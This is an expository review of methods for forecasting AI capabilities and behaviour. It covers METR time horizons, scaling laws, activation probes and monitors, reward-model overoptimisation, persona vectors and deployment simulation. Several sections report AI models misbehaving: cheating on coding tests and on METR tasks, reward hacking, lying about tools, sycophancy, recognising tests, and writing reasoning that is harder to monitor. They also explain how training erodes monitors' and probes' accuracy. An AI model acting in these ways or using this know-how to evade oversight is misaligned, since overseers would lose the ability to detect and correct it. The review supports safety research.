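A scaling law normally requires training many models of different sizes. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that were already public. The method first summarises each model's benchmark scores in a few numbers that measure general capabilities. In simplified form, with a single capability S, the law for a family of models such as Llama is

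S = u + v·log C, y = g(S).

C is training compute, and y is the score on a harder task. The constants u and v differ between model families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The S-shaped function g is the same for all families. With this approach, Ruan predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, and also forecast the benefit of prompting models to reason step by step.

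The paper dates from May 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, and there seems to be no published test of the law on such models. The first equation would probably need new constants for a reasoning model, even one built on a familiar base model, and fitting those constants takes several models trained the same way. The second equation might still hold if reasoning training raises scores on simple tests and agent tasks together. If it mostly raises scores on mathematics tests, g will overestimate what the model can do as an agent.

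### Release date as a predictor

The best-known trend in AI capabilities uses no information about a model except its release date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure behind it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that one can write as

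P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

Here, t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and k = 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, had time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Its doubling time for the full period is 196 days, close to the first estimate, but it falls to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

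Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in these data. The next table projects that horizon forward to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and then projects Opus 4.5's measured horizon forward another year. The slowest rate, a doubling every 207 days, is close to the original trend.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
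|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 150 minutes | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 254 minutes | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 503 minutes | 92 hours |

METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729. The slow forecast falls just below this interval, and the fast forecast falls well inside it. But METR fitted the fast forecast's 89-day rate afterwards, to data that included Opus 4.5, so the match is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the result. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, even the slow rate gives 264 minutes, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.5.

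METR's January table also predates a March 2026 correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% and left Sonnet's unchanged, Opus 4.5's value would be 256 minutes, which is proportionally closer to the slow forecast than to the fast one.

### Did the trend break in 2024?

*METR time horizons now 10x year* recounts that, before this result, METR's original report had noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, although it had only six data points for this. Doubling at those rates over the nine months from Sonnet to Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of between 209 and 480 minutes, and the measured horizon was 320. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

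Another reason to believe in faster growth is that the doubling time is less sensitive to measurement errors than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the slope.

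The choice of tasks matters more. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for the models tested hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small gain in ability could therefore lengthen a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger gain. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so models' horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025. The trend would therefore exaggerate the growth in ability over those years, but this effect can't explain the rise from 60 to 320 minutes.

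Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units in which equal steps always represent equal improvements. Growth can therefore appear to accelerate on one measure and stay steady on another. This weakens the claim that AI itself is improving faster, because that claim is about the underlying construct, but forecasters can still predict the measured horizon.

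The evidence that horizons grew faster after 2024 is fairly good, but a dozen or so noisy points can't show whether the trend changed suddenly or gradually. A steeper straight line fits the recent models about as well as a break does. The difference matters mainly for forecasts. Assuming a steady 89-day doubling gives a forecast of 92 hours for November 2026, but the forecast is lower if reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost.

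### When the tasks run out

Measurement problems made it hard to tell which forecast was right. A horizon can be estimated well only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and the best models failed few of METR's. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR says that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

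Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours. The slow trend predicted about 7 hours by then, which is within that interval, so the estimate did not rule it out. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher already considered their own forecasts of AI's software engineering capabilities, made a month earlier, much too conservative.

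METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Results also began to depend heavily on scoring rules. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. These estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at the 89-day doubling time.

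Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if one requires 80% success instead of 50%. With k = 1 in the formula above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours, where METR has more tasks. Using the 80% horizon delays the problem, but evaluators will eventually need harder tasks.

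New tasks can change the estimates even for old models. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. A forecaster who compared a prediction based on the old tasks with a result from the new ones could mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster or slower progress. Measuring some models on both sets, as METR did, makes it possible to separate that effect from a real change in the rate of progress.

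### What the November 2026 updates add

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

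This difference may partly reflect how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, and METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring. So a given horizon may indicate less ability at other kinds of work after 2024 than it did before. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already large. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task that models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But staff may give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

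The trend may also have changed again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

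In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

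## Do safety measurements made during training keep their meaning?

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a model can do. Developers also want to know, before training ends, how the finished model will behave, for example whether it will help with cyberattacks or deceive users. They have several fast signals for predicting this, but a signal can stop predicting behavior when the inputs change, the model changes, or developers train the model to improve the signal itself.

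### How developers fit the signals

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Developers collect texts with known labels, such as harmful (1) and harmless (0), run the model over them and record the activations xⱼ at one layer. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum at each of the n tokens and averages:

s = b + (1/n)·Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

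Developers choose the weights w and the constant b so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)) comes as close as possible to the labels. They then set a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

A monitor is a language model that reads another model's output and scores how suspicious it is, say from 0 to 10. Developers write the monitor's instructions and choose a threshold, but they usually don't tune anything else.

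A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers fit it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r is the score the reward model gives. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they push the model towards high scores from the start.

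### When only the inputs change

A probe can fail even if the model hasn't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly harmless code. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed and its false alarms on long harmless prompts.

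| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
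| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 8 each, every other token scores 0, and the threshold is 0.5. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 0.8, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is below 0.001, so the probe misses it. The same average score means a different chance of an attack in a long prompt than in a short one, which is concept shift, even though the model responds to the request itself as before. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but with so many other tokens the request still gets too little weight.

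Taking the maximum instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. The rolling-window probe compromises by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and taking the highest of these averages, so a short request still stands out but a single odd token matters less.

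Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well on long prompts without the extra resources.

No remedy did as well on multi-turn attacks, conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included synthetic examples of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not fully solve the problems posed by this shift or by deliberately disguised requests.

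They also combined the probe with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system uses the probe's score when it is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain prompts to the monitor. Sending about 8% of prompts to the monitor gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, although the error bars are wide. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. A classifier can therefore have an overall error below 3% and still miss a quarter of one kind of attack.

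### When the model changes underneath the probe

A model's activations change during training, even if the developer never uses a probe as a training target. A probe fitted on one checkpoint tests for a property along a particular direction in the activations. Later training can move that property to another direction without removing it.

How quickly safety measurements lose their meaning during training seems to vary a great deal. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the new activations back towards the old ones recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and a more general linear correction recovered the rest. The activations therefore still contained the information, and the paper concludes that anyone monitoring a model in training with probes has to recalibrate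 them.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found much more stability between the end of pretraining and the finished model. It used probes that detect who wrote a text, and measured their accuracy with d′, the gap between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Moving a probe from one checkpoint to the other lowered d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth in the model. If scores are normally distributed, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1.85 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

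That result holds for activations at the tokens of the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes carried over only partly, and in one model hardly at all. A probe for future conduct may depend more on that position. Authorship is also a simpler property than an intention to deceive.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise supports reusing probes when developers train a model to imitate another model's outputs. In a preliminary run with reinforcement learning, a probe's AUROC changed even less, by at most 0.002. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning from this result, because the models' activations had barely changed.

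How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes for benchmark performance on early checkpoints and applied them to later ones. One design, fitted at step 200,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. On a model from a different family, the first design had an AUROC of 0.74 on a checkpoint more than two million steps after the one it was fitted on.

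All these tests show whether an old probe works on a newer model, which is easier than predicting the newer model's behavior from the older model's score. A deception probe may be accurate at every checkpoint and still detect little deception at day 28 because the training that produces deception has not started yet.

### Reward models under optimisation

A more serious change occurs when developers train on the signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those pairs. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

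They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed

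R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The next table uses invented constants, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the proxy score is simply 0.8d.

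| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

A developer who sees only the proxy score would choose n = 60,000, although the answers are worse there than at n = 10. The proxy may have been accurate on ordinary answers, but optimisation finds answers that score well for reasons other than quality, so the proxy is no longer a valid surrogate for quality.

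Part of the gap comes from ordinary error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. For answers with a proxy score of p, the expected true score is then

p · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real. This would slow the rise in the gold score but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must behave differently or that other mechanisms also contribute.

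The loss of validity was predictable. The formula for best-of-n was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate when tested up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In principle, a developer could buy human judgments at mild levels of optimisation and estimate where the peak lies. That estimate would apply to only one method, however, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Penalising this distance did not improve the gold score at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

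*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model can't exceed

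σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is below about log(pM), more optimisation can still help. Beyond that point it can't, and it risks making the answers worse. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so a developer who collects 500 times as much preference data gains only modestly and should allow only a little more optimisation.

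In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew in proportion to √(log M), apart from a constant, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the exact shape comes from the two larger ones. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected among existing answers instead of training a model on the rewards, which leaves open whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning in practice.

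### Training against a probe

Developers can also train a model to lower a probe's score, hoping to remove the behaviour the probe detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It compared frozen probes, which keep their original weights, with probes refitted after every training step.

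Models trained against frozen probes soon got better probe scores but kept much of their harmful behaviour, so the probes no longer predicted that behaviour well. With continuously refitted probes, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved, while general ability stayed nearly the same. The researchers measured harmfulness and honesty from the models' answers, using 100 prompts for each, so this improvement doesn't depend on the probes' scores.

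After training, a newly fitted probe could still detect the property about as well as one fitted on the original model. A developer who trains against a probe should therefore stop using the old probe's score as evidence, but may be able to fit a new probe. Fitting one requires correctly labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, which are easy to collect for harmful answers but harder to collect for a kind of deception that nobody has recognised yet. Models much larger than these may respond differently.

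### Measures kept in reserve

Training on a measure can make it invalid, so developers may keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. This works if training against one measure leaves the others valid.

Researchers tested this in July 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on programming exercises in a few dozen reinforcement learning runs. The model could cheat by writing code that satisfied only the visible test. It received a reward for passing, minus a penalty based on one measure's suspicion score. Four of the study's six measures came from a stronger and a weaker monitor, each reading either the model's output alone or its output and reasoning. The other two were linear probes. On example solutions, the AUROC was 0.99 for the stronger monitor and 0.90 for the weaker. The probes read each solution through a frozen copy of the original model, so they could lose accuracy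 only through changes in what the model wrote.

Training against a probe made all the monitors worse at separating cheating from honest solutions. It may have hurt the monitors more than it hurt the other probe. Training against the weaker monitor tended to make the probes worse, while training against the stronger monitor generally made the other measures better. In comparison runs with no penalty, most measures also lost a little accuracy.

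The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure: lower scores for cheating solutions, and loss of separation between cheating and honest ones. Suppose cheating solutions used to score 0.9 on average and honest ones 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. If the cheating solutions now score 0.4, the old threshold misses most of them, but a threshold of 0.25 would still work. If the honest solutions rise to 0.4 as well, no threshold helps. In one run, the AUROC of a strong monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because honest solutions began to get higher suspicion scores. Across the runs, lower scores for cheating spread from one measure to another more than loss of separation did. Setting new thresholds with fresh labelled cases may therefore make some reserved measures usable again.

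The researchers stress that they used one starting model, one environment and small samples, and that no single figure deserves much confidence. They could not have predicted how training against monitors would affect probes, or how training against probes would affect monitors. A developer therefore can't assume that a measure is independent of the one used in training just because the two work differently.

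A developer can substantially overestimate how many passing models behave as intended if training has changed a test's pass rates. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models behave as intended, and a reserved test passes 90% of these and 30% of the others. Among the models that pass, 75% behave as intended. If training on another measure has raised the pass rate of the misbehaving models from 30% to 60%, only 60% of the models that pass behave as intended, but the developer still believes that 75% do.

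Training directly on the reserved test could sometimes be the better choice. If every model then passes and 80% of them behave as intended, the developer has a better chance of getting a good model than the original 75%. If the share that behaves as intended rises only from 50% to 60%, the chance is worse than 75%. In either case, the developer can no longer use the test to find out which happened. Checking a reserved measure several times during training gives earlier warning, since the losses in the July experiments usually built up gradually. But a developer who adjusts the training whenever the result looks bad is in effect training on that measure too.

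Training can also change written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. A monitor can use this text to detect misconduct that the answer alone would not reveal, but only if the relevant considerations appear in it. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models, though its findings that the model could evade monitoring came largely from tests that instructed it to. A monitor's accuracy on one generation of models may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the next.

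### Forecasting traits from the training data

The clearest success among these signals is a forecast that developers can make before training begins. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one, the researchers give the model prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is then the difference between two averages:

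v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Adding v to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, so the vector influences behaviour as well as correlating with it.

To make the forecast, the researchers measure how strongly a set of training answers points along v, then subtract the same measurement for the answers the model would have given to those prompts on its own. They call the result the projection difference. If the training answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.9, the difference is +1.2, and fine-tuning on the training answers should make the model more sycophantic. The subtraction matters because training a model on answers it would have given anyway changes it little.

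Anthropic tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. The projections predicted well which data sets would induce which traits. Many of those data sets had been built to induce bad traits, which makes them easier to tell apart than ordinary data.

A harder test used a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned models on samples with the highest projection differences, samples with the lowest, and random samples. The high group produced more of the trait than the random group, and the low group typically produced less. This held after another language model removed samples that openly showed the trait. Choosing extreme values also put some selection pressure on the signal, and it still predicted the direction of the change, though the test did not require it to predict the exact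 amount.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the forecast on other models. The forecast depends on fine-tuning changing the trait largely through the direction that v measures, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers causal evidence for something similar. The study removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise makes a model misbehave broadly. Broad misalignment fell to 0%, compared with 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed.

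The directions also seem to persist through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found that they could still steer the finished assistant. Steering is a weaker test than forecasting, because a direction can affect behaviour when researchers steer with it even if ordinary training changes the trait through a different mechanism.

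Other results suggest that the method will work better for some traits than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) varied how strongly a model's instructions called for a trait and compared this with the model's score along the vector. The instructions explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for making up facts. Sycophancy and making up facts are among the traits Anthropic used, so its forecast may have worked even though the vectors were rather imprecise. Perhaps averaging over a whole data set removes much of the noise.

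For some traits, the standard procedure finds no usable vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) could obtain one from a related fine-tuned model, but does not establish whether its overall map of traits applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.

A vector can also measure more than its label suggests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering with them during fine-tuning mostly made the models safer, except for the sycophancy vector in a Llama model. Each result comes from a single run, so the exception could be chance. If the overlap is real, a developer who filters training data by sycophancy score may also change how often the model refuses, and would need to measure refusals separately to notice.

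## Can tests before release predict how a model behaves in use?

Even tests of the finished model may poorly predict how it behaves with real users. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an update of GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out unsafe replies. According to OpenAI's report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), 9.9% of the model's messages in the self-harm test broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in such replies when it tried the update with real users. The report gives no figures for that trial, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

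Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons why ordinary tests are bad at predicting how a model behaves in real use. Developers often pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in tests is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday conversations. A fixed set of prompts covers only the problems someone thought of. Models can often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. Their alternative is deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real messages that users sent to the old one.

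### The five steps

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. **Replay.** The new model, X, writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has counted before.
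4. **Forecast.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

The method assumes that a model shows a behavior about as often in real use as it does when answering openings taken from another model's conversations.

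Each simulated conversation contains only one new reply, so the method can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

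Misbehaviour rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so the researchers measured most errors as ratios:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The error is a ratio, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The calculation uses a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K flagged replies out of N, which avoids dividing by zero when the grader flags nothing.

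### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These exist only for disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Across three releases, the rate of such content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

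Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties. No tested model failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no direction, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other 10 cases, the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times and the simulation 9 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

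A set of difficult prompts can overstate how much a model has improved. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

### Predicting the rate

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, but that doesn't show whether the simulation beats a persistence forecast, which assumes that rates stay the same. The table compares the two for eight of the 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

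| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
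| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted an increase in lies about tools, which tripled. It also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become less common, but both became more common.

For their formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the observed share q with

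loss = −(q·log p + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)).

The loss is lowest when p equals q, and errors on common misbehaviours raise it most. Fabricated facts therefore raised the simulation's loss more than calculator hacking did, even though their ratio was much smaller. Averaged over all 20 types, the simulation's loss was slightly higher than the persistence forecast's. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate.

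This result depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. The simulation would have had the lower average loss if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. Twenty types of misbehaviour from one release are too few to settle which method is better.

The timing of the forecasts also affects how much the tests prove. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found and corrected two mistakes. One was a typo in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which made the persistence forecast look worse than it was. The other had weakened the forecasts from challenging prompts.

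| Version | Simulation beat persistence | Simulation beat challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation either, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The challenging prompts were also a weak alternative for predicting rates. To turn test failures into a rate, the researchers fitted a line with two constants to only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, this method forecast 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

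### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

The forecast of 1.7 could have been too low because users asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The full error then splits into two factors:

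r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4→5.2)].

The ratio r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.4) measures the environment error, because only the environment differs. The ratio r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4→5.2) measures the effect of changed users, because only the openings differ.

The real rate of calculator hacking was about 21 times the simulated rate (35.2/1.7). The researchers report that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any type would have been a factor of about 2.5, which limits the effect of changed users to that factor. Even if GPT-5.4 had replayed its own conversations, the simulated rate would have been at most about 1.7 × 2.5 = 4.3, roughly an eighth of the real rate, so the environment must explain the rest.

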